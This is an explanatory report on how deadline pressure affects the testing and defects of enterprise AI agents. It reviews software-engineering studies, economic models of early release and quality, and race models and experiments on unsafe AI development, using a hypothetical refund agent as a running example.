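Investors can impose a deadline even when no buyer does. A start-up with nine months of cash left may need a launch to raise more, and slow sales make that need greater. If many buyers are stuck in pilots, their slowness may therefore make some vendors hurry more. The engineers would then lose the same five weeks even if a retailer offered to wait until January.

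Model developers also set deadlines for vendors. When a developer withdraws a model, the vendor has to move its agent to another before the old one stops working. If the developer gives eight weeks' notice and the vendor's engineers need 12 weeks to adapt and retest the agent, the schedule pressure is (12 − 8) ÷ 12, or 0.33. A new model can create similar pressure when the vendor wants to offer it on release day. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) lists model changes among the challenges that seven technology leaders saw for 2027. Buyers who insist on retesting before they accept a new model slow the vendor down.

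Pressure from rival vendors is harder to separate from pressure from buyers. A vendor loses sales to a competitor's earlier launch only if some customers would rather switch than wait, so a rival's launch can put a vendor under pressure from impatient buyers it has never spoken to. Managers may also copy a rival out of fear, without checking whether any customer is about to leave.

Launch dates could help distinguish these causes. If buyers set the pace, releases should cluster before dates that matter to them, such as the start of a budget year or the Christmas season, and a vendor should relax its schedule when a large customer postpones. Releases that follow within days of a new model or a competitor's announcement would suggest that those events set the pace instead. Vendors' internal records would be better evidence because they could show the engineers' estimates, the date the customer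 first requested, and who shortened the schedule. No known study has compared such records for enterprise agents.

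## What studies of software projects found about schedule pressure, testing and defects

Researchers have studied schedule pressure in ordinary software projects since the 1980s, and most of their results link it to lower quality. There is fairly good evidence that hurried teams skip checks, but much weaker evidence on how many extra faults result, partly because teams that test less also find fewer of their own mistakes.

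### How the largest review counted

Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers and put 13 of them in a table of measured effects. They included only papers that measured actual outcomes and ran statistical tests, so they left out questionnaires. By their count, nine papers found lower quality under time pressure and three found the opposite. *What do we know about time pressure in software development?* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2020) summarises the same review for practitioners and adds no separate evidence.

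All three papers on the opposite side are also among the nine, because each reported results in both directions. Two papers, by Hale and colleagues and by Nan and colleagues, found no clear effect and are in the table but in neither total. Counting each paper once, six link pressure only to lower quality, three link it to both lower and higher quality, one links it only to higher quality, one gives no direction, and two have no data on quality. If pressure made no difference and each of the seven one-sided papers were equally likely to point either way, at least six would point to lower quality about 6% of the time. Kuutila and colleagues also warn that researchers who find no effect may have more trouble publishing.

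The review deliberately sets no threshold for statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if pressure had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Two of the nine papers have p-values of 0.4 and 0.342 for lower quality. A sensible reason to include them is that many results with p-values of 0.06 in the same direction would together be good evidence, which a strict threshold would hide. But a simple tally gives a p-value of 0.4 the same weight as one below 0.001.

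"Quality" also means very different things across the nine papers. Fehrenbacher and Smith tracked people's eyes as they chose software to buy, and the significant result was for the number of times their gaze came to rest. Langer and colleagues found that clients were less satisfied with projects under schedule pressure, possibly because those projects also cost more. Only four of the nine papers counted faults in companies' own software. One of these has the p-value of 0.4, and another reports only a raw correlation. The other two are *Sources of errors in distributed development projects* (Cataldo, 2010) and a 2011 paper by Cataldo and Herbsleb. The best statistical evidence that pressure adds faults to real products therefore comes largely from one researcher.

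Basten reviewed 13 papers, 11 of which are also in the larger review. He listed an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen among the positive effects of time pressure, but Kuutila and colleagues counted the same experiment as evidence of lower quality. Both readings are defensible, because each tester under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per hour.

### Projects with more faults

Cataldo analysed 209 projects whose teams worked in different places and compared several possible sources of error, including the teams' experience, their geographic spread, the technical properties of the product and time pressure. According to Kuutila and colleagues, time pressure was the most important of these. The expected number of defects was 47.1% higher at the highest level of time pressure than at the lowest. Most projects lie between these extremes, so the typical difference between two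 projects would be smaller.

Kuutila and colleagues describe Cataldo's measure of pressure in one place as the number of tasks under way at once, and in another as the month-to-month variation in completed change requests. Neither measures weeks cut from an estimate. On the second description, a team that completes 20 requests every month for six months has the lowest possible score, while a team that completes five a month for five months and 95 in the sixth has a high score, although both complete 120. A rush before a deadline would produce that high score, but so would a burst of repairs to a product that was already full of faults. The 47.1% figure is therefore better evidence that uneven, crowded work is associated with defects than that a shorter schedule causes them.

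Cataldo and Herbsleb (2011) studied integration failures in a single project with 1.5 million lines of code and 1,195 features. An integration failure occurs when a feature does not work once engineers combine it with the rest of the product. Each additional week spent on a feature was associated with a 0.8% lower likelihood of failure. Because all the features came from one project, differences between companies cannot explain this result. The effect is small. Five extra weeks would lower the likelihood by about 4%, so a feature with a 20% chance of failing would still have a chance of about 19%. If managers gave harder features more time, the true benefit of a week could be larger than 0.8%.

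The most quoted evidence that deadlines cause defects comes from Lucent, a telecommunications company. *Classification and evaluation of defects in a project retrospective* (Leszak, Perry and Stoll, 2002) describes how the company examined a product for optical networks after 180 people had worked on it for 19 months. The software had about 900,000 lines, roughly half of them new. For each part of the product, analysts took a random sample of about 40 defect reports and added five to ten that they chose themselves, for example because a defect had hurt the project badly. They recorded when the team found each defect, how much work it took to repair, and what caused it.

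According to Kuutila and colleagues, an earlier report on this investigation identified time pressure as a root cause of 40% of the defects. The share was 70% for faults in algorithms, where the code computed something wrongly or inefficiently, and 17% for missing or wrong functions.

A longer schedule might not have prevented 40% of the defects. Analysts could name several causes for the same defect, such as time pressure, a lack of knowledge and an incomplete review, and removing one might not have been enough. They were also judging their own organisation's work, and may have preferred to blame the schedule rather than a colleague. Leszak and colleagues acknowledge that analysts often disagreed about the same defect. They had planned formal training to make the judgements more consistent but ran short of time, though they did make informal checks and correct inconsistencies. A bigger problem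 is that Lucent had no version of the project with a looser schedule for comparison, so nobody knows how many of these defects would have occurred anyway.

Verner and colleagues (2008) studied failed projects, which raises the same difficulty. According to Kuutila and colleagues, the delivery date had affected the development process in 93% of failures, and the team had underestimated the project in 81%. In six of eight projects, an aggressive date led the team to omit quality checks, and the project then failed. The 93% must describe a larger group, since no number of projects out of eight gives that percentage. These cases make it plausible that deadlines lead teams to skip checks and that projects fail as a result. They do not show how often hurried projects succeed, and 60% to 80% of software projects run late in the surveys that Kuutila and colleagues cite. A failed project may also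 have been cancelled, in which case its faults never reached users.

### Projects without more faults

Nan and colleagues, who devised the formula for schedule pressure, found that pressure had no significant effect on quality. They measured quality as lines of code per defect found in the last two stages of testing, and adjusted for the product's size and complexity and for how disciplined the company's development process was. They suggested that this was because teams with plenty of time spend it on planning, which does little for quality, while teams under heavy pressure do extra work to keep quality up.

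Their data are weak evidence. Nan and colleagues had predicted no effect, and a small sample makes a real effect hard to detect. Their other results are also hard to believe as advice. In their model, projects finished soonest when managers cut the team's estimate by 55%, and took the least work when managers cut it by 74%. For the refund agent, whose engineers asked for 14 weeks, these cuts would leave about six and four weeks. Either the teams in the sample had asked for far more time than they needed, or the model fits poorly at high levels of pressure.

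*Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) reports a stronger null result. The study covered 37 projects at four outsourcing companies rated level 5, the highest, on the Capability Maturity Model, a scale for how well a company defines, measures and improves its software development. Nearly all the projects were business applications, as an enterprise agent is. Agrawal and Chari used the same formula for schedule pressure. They measured quality by counting the defects found in the first three months of customer use, which is very close to the escaped defects in the second premise.

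Only product size had a significant effect on the number of escaped defects. Doubling the lines of code was associated with about 23% more of them, and Agrawal and Chari's equation predicts about 23 for a product of average size, 360,000 lines. Schedule pressure, complexity, staff skill and the number of requirement changes did not significantly improve the prediction. Agrawal and Chari conclude that a highly disciplined process reduces the influence of nearly every factor except size.

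However, the study had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Managers had accepted the team's estimate in full in 21 of the 37 projects, leaving only 16 in which the team was under pressure. Defect data were missing for six projects, so the result was based on between ten and 16 pressured projects. Pressure was associated with more defects, with a p-value of 0.4, which the review includes in its tally. The companies also chose which projects to report, partly by how easily they could match product size to hours worked, and they may have had the best records for projects that had gone smoothly.

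Even so, a good process may plausibly protect against pressure, and the differences between processes can be large. Agrawal and Chari cite a report from Motorola in which defects fell from 890 to about 126 per million lines as a unit rose from level 2 to level 5. That is a sevenfold difference, compared with the 47.1% between Cataldo's extremes. The unit may have changed in other ways as it improved, but an agent vendor's usual way of working could matter more than losing a few weeks on one project. Few start-ups selling agents are likely to work like an outsourcing company at level 5.

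Hale, Hale and Smith (2011) studied repairs and improvements to existing software at a company at level 3. According to Kuutila and colleagues, projects with hurried schedules did not have significantly more defects than the others (p = 0.4). This result is useful because the company was less exceptional than those at level 5. But repairing a working product is often a smaller and better understood job than building a new one, and managers may have hurried the jobs they considered safe to hurry.

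The review counts the last of these studies on both sides of its tally, although the researchers were not testing for an effect on quality. In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, Nan and Harter (2009) asked how pressure changed the time and work a project needed, and controlled for quality. A Norwegian summary, *Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?* ("What happens when the budget or delivery date is squeezed?"), gives the sample as 66 projects. Cutting the budget by up to about 10% seemed to make teams more productive, while cuts above 25% made them less productive. Schedule pressure showed no such pattern.

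Kuutila and colleagues took two correlations from the 2009 paper's appendix, −0.51 between quality and budget pressure and 0.51 between quality and schedule pressure. They treated the quality measure as defects per unit of size, which would mean that defects rose with schedule pressure and fell with budget pressure. But Nan had measured quality as lines of code per defect in 2003, and if the 2009 figures follow that convention, both conclusions reverse. The correlations also don't account for size, complexity or process. They are not a sound reason to count the paper as evidence that either kind of pressure raises or lowers quality.

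### What happens to testers in experiments

In experiments, researchers decide who has less time, which avoids the problem of hard projects being both late and faulty. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013) had students test software by hand, some with restricted time. The hurried testers found fewer defects each but more per hour, and both differences were far too large to be chance. For example, a tester with ten hours might find ten faults in the refund agent, while one with four hours finds six. The second tester finds 1.5 faults an hour instead of one, but misses four that more time would have revealed.

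Mäntylä and Itkonen found that several hurried testers did better together than one with plenty of time. Their combined results could match the single tester's number of defects with 59% less effort, or find 71% more defects with the same effort. People notice different things, and each of them finds the obvious defects early. A vendor with only a week left for testing could therefore make up for some of the lost time by using five testers that week, since a shorter schedule does less harm if the total hours stay the same. However, someone would have to sort through many duplicate reports.

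Mäntylä and colleagues (2014) found a smaller effect in another experiment, where they rewarded students for finishing early while reviewing a list of requirements or writing test cases. Reviewers under pressure found somewhat fewer defects, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.342). The quality of the test cases hardly differed. In both tasks, students under pressure achieved more per hour. A reward for speed is probably milder pressure than a fixed time limit, because students who need more time can give up the reward.

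Some tasks seem hard to speed up. Topi, Valacich and Hoffer (2005) gave people different amounts of time to write database queries. People with less time didn't work any faster, and they completed fewer correct queries, although the difference was clear only for simple tasks. Kuutila and colleagues considered this result alongside the 70% figure for algorithm faults at Lucent and suggested that tight deadlines harm work on algorithms more than other work. They call the evidence partial, and it comes from two very different settings.

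These experiments used short tasks and mostly student participants, so they don't measure how three months of long days affect professionals. Participants were also looking for faults that appear when a tester tries the right input, whereas an agent's rare failures take thousands of trials to find, however skilled the tester is. A computer can run those trials overnight, but people still have to write realistic requests and decide whether each doubtful refund was correct, and deadline pressure can still affect that work.

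### Which checks teams skip first

Surveys and interviews give a fairly consistent account of what hurried teams drop. People have little reason to exaggerate their own shortcuts, though they may exaggerate how far the schedule forced them. Kuutila and colleagues collected evidence on several kinds of check:

- **Reviews.** In a survey of 226 people from companies of different sizes and countries, time pressure was the most common obstacle to software reviews, in which colleagues read a document or piece of code to find mistakes. Respondents named it 75% of the time.
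- **Unit tests.** Developers who spoke to Rahmandad and Weiss said that under pressure they began to omit these tests, each of which checks one small piece of code, along with code reviews. Cao and colleagues heard the same about unit tests from teams that work in short cycles.
- **Documentation.** Lack of time or budget was the most common reason that designers gave Tang and colleagues for not recording why they had made a decision.
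- **Working in pairs.** Plonka and colleagues studied 31 developers at four companies and found that they avoided programming in pairs near a release date. Pairing provides a continuous review, since one person watches what the other writes.

A product can appear finished without these checks. If the refund agent's engineers leave out the payment connection, the retailer will notice in the first demonstration, but the demonstration will look the same whether or not anyone has reviewed the connection's code.

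Formal testing at the end of a project also suffers because it comes last in the schedule. Suppose the refund agent's engineers have nine weeks and plan six for building and three for testing. If building takes two weeks longer than planned and the launch date stays the same, only one week is left for testing. Deak and colleagues, quoted by Basten, described time pressure as the tendency of testing time to shrink from the original estimate. Teams that test as they build are less exposed to this, although researchers have reported neglected testing in those teams too.

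Leszak and colleagues provide the most direct evidence linking skipped checks to faults. They compared the defects in Lucent's software components with how closely the teams had followed the company's required process, including unit tests and inspections. Components had more defects where teams had skipped more steps, a relationship they call "stunningly clear" but also describe as an accidental finding that needs further study. Difficult or late components may have had more faults to begin with and less time for checks. Skipping an early check also leaves the faults it would have caught for later tests to find, which raises the later count even if the total number of faults is the same.

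Skipping checks may not save much time. Ebert and Jones (2009) observed that projects that remove a higher share of their defects tend to have shorter schedules, because delays usually arise in testing and a program with too many faults can't get through it. Staudenmayer and colleagues studied a large software company that added buffer periods after several weeks of ordinary development, during which coding stopped and teams had no assigned tasks. Teams with buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. A vendor that drops unit tests to meet a 1 October deadline could therefore lose the saved days later in the project, if it does enough testing then to notice the faults.

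Pressure can also spread a bad solution. At a telecommunications company that Lavallée and Robillard (2015) observed, a technical problem needed a single company-wide repair, but no team wanted to pay for it from its own budget, so at least 12 teams each made a cheap patch. An agent vendor could do something similar by adding a line to each customer's instructions ("never refund more than the order value") when the payment tool should reject such requests. Each customer's refund limit would then depend on the model following that instruction.

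This research predates the widespread use of AI coding tools. If a tool writes code in a day that used to take engineers a week, checking becomes a larger share of the work, and the engineers have to check code that none of them wrote. A vendor could use the saved days for testing or promise an earlier release date. DORA's 2025 survey found that greater AI use was associated with more instability, which is consistent with checks falling behind output, but the survey did not measure deadlines.

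### What else could explain the results

Project difficulty is the most obvious confounder. Nan and colleagues measured complexity to separate it from schedule pressure, as did Agrawal and Chari, and Cataldo included technical properties of the product. The studies at Lucent and of failed projects did not adjust for difficulty. Complexity scores rely on judgement, so some of the effect of difficulty probably remains in the results.

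Changing requirements can also cause both time pressure and faults. If the retailer decides in week six that the agent should handle exchanges too, the engineers have less time for everything else, and the new function may conflict with the old design. Ferreira and colleagues found in a survey that frequent changes cause time pressure, which increases errors. The changes themselves would probably have caused some of those errors even with a later launch date.

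Defects can also cause schedule pressure. A product with many faults stays in testing longer than planned, and the team falls behind. A study that measures pressure near the end of the project will then find the most defects in the hurried teams, because the defects made them hurry. Studies that calculate pressure from the original estimate and the date set at the start avoid this problem, which is a good reason to prefer the formula to asking people afterwards how rushed they felt.

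Other confounders can hide the harm done by schedule pressure. Managers may give urgent work to their best people. Langer and colleagues found that difficult projects did better than standard ones on cost and client satisfaction, and they attributed this to the practical intelligence of the project managers. A company can also add staff when it shortens a schedule. According to *Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?*, Nan and Harter thought that extra resources had offset the harm from heavy schedule pressure in their sample. Such projects are a poor guide to what happens when a vendor shortens its schedule without adding staff.

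Poor estimates make the comparison even less clear. In *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2005) compared the shortening of schedules in 161 industry projects with the ratings in a standard cost model, and concluded that people are generally optimistic when they estimate the amount of shortening. Engineers may also adjust an estimate before anyone cuts it. At a company that Jemielniak (2009) studied, some admitted that estimating had become guessing what managers and customers wanted to hear. If the refund agent's engineers expect the retailer to insist on nine weeks and therefore ask for nine, the formula gives a pressure of zero. This could have happened in some of the 21 projects in which managers accepted the team's estimate. Counting hurried projects as unhurried shrinks the difference between the groups and makes a real effect harder to detect.

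### Counting defects when there is less testing

A team can count only the defects that someone finds. Less testing therefore lowers the count even when the product is worse:

defects counted in testing = defects present × share that testing finds

Suppose the refund agent has 40,000 lines of code. If the engineers have 14 weeks, they make 100 mistakes and testing catches 80% of them. If they have nine weeks, they make 120 and testing catches 50%.

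| | 14 weeks | 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 100 | 120 |
| Defects counted in testing | 80 | 60 |
| Defects that reach the retailer | 20 | 60 |
| Lines of code per counted defect | 500 | 667 |

In this invented example, three times as many defects reach the retailer in the hurried version, yet it scores a third better on lines of code per counted defect, the measure that Nan and colleagues used. They found no effect, but they could have missed a harmful one if hurried teams in their sample also tested less. Their finding could also be correct, if the company required the same tests on every project. Their analysis cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it doesn't include the amount of testing.

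The experiments show that testing catches a smaller share of defects under time pressure. In the clearest one, hurried testers found fewer of the defects in front of them. The review counts finding fewer defects as lower quality in testing experiments, because the testers missed some, but as higher quality in company projects, because the product supposedly contains fewer. Each convention makes sense in its own setting, but testers on a company project under pressure are hurried too, so they may report fewer defects because they missed more.

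Counting defects after release largely avoids the problem, so the null result from Agrawal and Chari deserves more attention than its small sample suggests. If skipped tests had let many more faults through in those projects, customers would have found at least some of them. However, faults surface sooner in a product with more users, and a three-month count misses any that take longer to appear. It also counts a misspelt label the same as a payment to the wrong person. A busy refund agent's mistakes on ordinary requests would probably show up within days, while a weakness to hostile messages could go uncounted until a customer sent one.

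## Why a vendor may ship before testing is finished

A vendor can have sound commercial reasons to release an agent before its engineers have finished testing it. Economists have modelled several of these reasons, from one developer's career worries to races between companies. The models' conclusions depend on their assumptions, and the models don't measure how often vendors behave this way. Stronger evidence comes from experiments and from two other fields, structural biology and drug approval, where researchers could measure quality.

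### What a missed deadline costs a developer

A developer on the refund agent might have three days to build a payment connection that takes six. She can report that she will be late or leave out checks that nobody will miss until later. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models this choice for developers who care about quality but fear that a missed deadline will damage their careers. In the model, their manager cannot see which choice they make.

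INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes one of Austin's examples. A team installing software in a new factory fell behind and took a shortcut. The team knew the shortcut would eventually crash the system, but by then its own role would be less obvious. It met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

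In the model, two developers each have a probability *p* of getting an impossible deadline. Basten and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, put numbers on the penalties. A developer who is the only one to miss a deadline loses 4 points. If both miss, neither loses anything, because lateness then looks normal. A shortcut harms the whole product, so it costs each developer 2 points if one of them takes it and 3 if both do. A developer who has an impossible deadline and expects her colleague to be honest therefore faces these costs:

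expected cost of reporting the delay = (1 − *p*) × 4

cost of taking the shortcut = 2

If 40% of deadlines are impossible, reporting loses 2.4 points and the shortcut loses fewer. If 90% are impossible, reporting loses only 0.4 points. The two losses are equal when 50% are impossible.

In this model, adding a little slack to deadlines can cause shortcuts, even though managers often add it to prevent them. Suppose 60% of deadlines are impossible to meet and nobody takes shortcuts, because everyone is often late. The manager adds enough slack to reduce the share to 40%. Lateness is now unusual enough to be embarrassing, so developers take shortcuts on all the tasks in that 40%. Enough slack to reduce the share to 10% would limit shortcuts to 10% of tasks, which is still more than at the start, when there were none.

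Austin concluded that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines that developers seldom meet. This depends on developers trusting each other not to take shortcuts. If a developer expects her colleague to take one, she loses 4 + 2*p* points by reporting a delay and 2 + *p* by taking a shortcut, so she does better with the shortcut whatever the value of *p*. A team used to hiding problems would therefore keep hiding them even if its deadlines became harder.

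Austin also recommended setting a realistic date for planning and an earlier target for the developers. The refund agent's vendor could promise the retailer a launch in 16 weeks and give its engineers an 11-week target that few people expect them to meet. That works only if the salesperson promises the retailer the later date. Once 1 October is in the contract, missing it costs the vendor money, no matter how often its staff finish late.

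Basten and colleagues tested the model twice, mostly with students. In the first study, 48 people in pairs chose between high and low quality over 48 rounds. In the second, 124 people did short web-programming tasks over 11 rounds.

| Study | Chance of an impossible deadline | Shortcuts when the deadline was impossible | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
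| Choices only | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| Programming | 90% | 40% | 36% |

People with an impossible deadline took fewer shortcuts when such deadlines were common, but still far more than the zero Austin predicted when over 50% of deadlines are impossible. In the programming study, the trend was not statistically significant when the researchers compared pairs of participants instead of single decisions (p = 0.173).

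The last column matters more for a product because it counts every shortcut that ends up in the product. In the programming study, the share in that column rose from 26% to 36% as impossible deadlines became more common, because people were tempted more often. Austin's mechanism seems real but too weak to make aggressive deadlines a safe policy.

### Selling first and fixing later

Managers may also knowingly release a product with faults. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that chooses when to release its software and how much to spend on patches, or repairs sent out after release. A patch costs about the same to write for 40 customers as for 40,000. A vendor that invests in patching can therefore afford to enter the market earlier, with more bugs, and fix them once it has more customers.

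Suppose a vendor can release the refund agent on 1 October or five weeks later. If it releases the agent on 1 October, it wins six more contracts at £50,000 each, but 40 more faults reach customers. Each fault costs £3,000 to repair, before or after release. Until the vendor repairs a fault, it also spends £100 per customer on support for that fault.

| | 1 October | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|
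| Contracts | 40 | 34 |
| Revenue | £2,000,000 | £1,700,000 |
| Repairing the 40 faults | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| Support for the 40 faults | £160,000 | £0 |
| Remainder | £1,720,000 | £1,580,000 |

The vendor is £140,000 better off with the early release. A company that sells physical goods would often find it more profitable to wait, because it has to repair each item separately. If every repair cost £500 per customer, the 40 repairs would cost £800,000 after an October release, and the vendor would be better off waiting.

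Early release can benefit buyers because they get to use the product sooner. In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a vendor with no competitors releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Arora and colleagues had also modelled two competing vendors in 2003. Competition led the vendor whose product was worth more to customers to release it earlier, and with more bugs, than a monopolist would have. But that vendor also spent more on patches, and its product was the better one to own despite the bugs.

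*Patching the Cloud* extends this line of work to software that runs on the vendor's own computers, as many agents do. In its model, such a vendor makes the most profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller share of them than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. This is true even though it bears more of the cost of defects, so making a vendor bear more of that cost does not necessarily make it wait.

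These models assume that a patch repairs the damage a fault has caused. Suppose that one of the refund agent's 40 faults makes it delete order records at four retailers before anyone notices, and each loses £200,000 because it had no usable backup. A patch prevents further deletions but does not restore the lost records. The total loss is £800,000, far more than the £140,000 the vendor gained by releasing early. Even so, a vendor that foresaw the loss would still release in October if it expected to pay less than 17.5% of it (£140,000 ÷ £800,000). Its share would depend partly on the liability terms in its contracts. If the vendor thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that such a fault existed, its expected loss would be £80,000 even if it had to compensate every retailer in full, so it would still gain by releasing early.

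Agents are also harder to patch than the software in these models. A new instruction that prevents one mistake can change how the agent handles other requests, so the vendor has to repeat its trials to be sure of the repair. A vendor that expects higher repair costs after release has a reason to find faults earlier. However, a vendor that hosts its agent can switch off a faulty tool for every customer at once.

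### What buyers cannot see

A vendor has less reason to finish testing if buyers cannot tell whether it did. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson applied economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market to security products. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, called lemons, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will pay $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, so buyers learn to expect a lemon and the price falls to $1,000.

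Two vendors of refund agents could be in a similar position to used-car sellers if one has spent 14 weeks on its product and the other nine. If the careful vendor charges more to cover the extra five weeks, a demonstration gives the retailer no evidence that the higher price is worth paying. A used car's quality is already fixed when its owner decides to sell it, but a vendor can still choose how much to test. Hidden quality therefore drives careful vendors out of the market and gives those that remain a reason to become less careful.

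Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that the lemons account assumes sellers know what they are selling, whereas sellers of security are as ill-informed as their customers. It cites a Forrester survey, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective even though the number and cost of incidents varied. The objection partly applies to agents, since a vendor that has run only 200 trials knows little about its agent's rare failures. But the vendor could learn more by running more trials, and it has little reason to pay for them if buyers will not reward the extra testing.

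Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but it matters who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. Under the later European scheme and its successor, the Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories to evaluate their products. According to Anderson, this led vendors to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions or finish soonest. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme satisfactory in none of them, though one would expect to find failures in disputed cases.

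Anderson also called the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, because being early can be worth so much. The advantage is greater when copies cost little to make and switching products is expensive. Refund agents fit this only partly. Switching is expensive for a retailer, but it gains little when other retailers use the same agent, and the vendor pays for computing on every refund. Arriving first is probably worth less to these vendors than it was to the makers of operating systems.

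Anderson also gives a reason to think that finishing the tests might not improve security much. He imagined a large product with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000 (Anderson gives 100,000, but his figures imply the lower number). The chance that these include the attacker's bug is about 1%, and five more weeks of testing would barely change it.

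The conclusion assumes that there are very many bugs and that all are equally hard to find. Anderson described ways around it, such as a single repair that removes a whole class of bugs or a critical part small enough to check completely. A refund limit enforced by the payment tool would work this way, because it would apply whatever a customer wrote. Rushing would harm security most if it prevented this kind of design work, and less if it only shortened the search for individual bugs.

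### Races between developers

A vendor that would prefer to wait may still ship early because it expects a rival to. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

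Each team also has a level of enmity, *e*, towards its rivals. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the version of this model in which every team knows the others' capabilities.

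Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.2 and chooses safety *s*. Its rival can overtake it by choosing safety just below *s* − 0.2. Overtaking is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The rival will therefore overtake whenever *es* is greater than 0.2, and the leader can prevent this only by keeping its own safety at or below 0.2 ÷ *e*. The leader chooses safety of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1, and safety of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster.

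In *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing more about rivals can also increase it, because a leader that knows its lead is small also knows how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead.

Several of these assumptions do not hold for enterprise agents. One vendor's launch does not end the competition, because its rivals can sell to other retailers the following month. A disaster in the model destroys everyone's prize, whereas a refund agent that pays fraudsters mainly hurts its own vendor and customers, and may send business to competitors. The teams in the model also choose only once, so it leaves out damage to a vendor's reputation. The model explains why rivals may each cut safety even though all would prefer that none did, but its probabilities do not apply to business software.

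Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dropped the assumption of a single choice. Two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from zero to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the two advance together, their profits grow in proportion to their speed. Starting level with safety research, both firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing if

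effective disaster risk ≥ (1 − *g*) × profit growth at full speed

If racing together would raise profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, pacing costs the firms five percentage points of growth a year. Pacing is worthwhile for them only if racing carries an effective disaster risk of at least 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh found that only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, either racing or pacing can be one at intermediate risk, and only pacing is one at high risk. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

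Both firms in this model share the risk, but vendors of refund agents share little risk unless one vendor's failure frightens buyers away from all such products. By the model's logic, they would therefore have little reason to hold back for each other's sake. The model leaves out each vendor's private reason to avoid harming its own customers.

### Experiments with safe and unsafe choices

People take risks in a laboratory version of such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which advanced the company by one step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The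 player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

Choosing Unsafe put only players who won or tied at risk of losing all their earnings from the game. Their chance of losing them was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, compared with 56% at maximums of 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

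The prize probably explains much of this. In a nine-round game against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe gets half the prize and a total of 59 points. Choosing Unsafe in just one round wins the whole prize and raises the total to 110.4. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe round in nine creates only a 10% risk of losing that total, so the expected total is about 99. A vendor that could win an entire market by being slightly ahead would face a similar temptation, but most agent vendors can't.

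Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one of the main analyses. This fits the idea that each competitor's haste encourages the other's, but the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was significantly associated with more Unsafe choices in one version of the analysis, and only when both players had just chosen Safe (p = 0.048). More importantly, the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people less safe, because every player had a rival throughout.

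*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) reports that seven language models playing the same game followed no common strategy. Some could state the rules but failed to keep track of the score, so their choices are a poor guide to how a company would behave.

### When being careful pays

Most of these results can reverse if failures cost vendors money. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which others may discover that a developer has been unsafe, and its products then earn nothing for that round. The payoffs from the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han show how likely discovery must be to deter unsafe development. Against a safe rival, a round of Unsafe pays 2.4 and a round of Safe pays 1. If discovery reduces the 2.4 to zero, Unsafe pays less on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 58% (1 − 1 ÷ 2.4). That is a high chance for each round, but a much lower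 one would deter a vendor if discovery meant losing its customers for several years.

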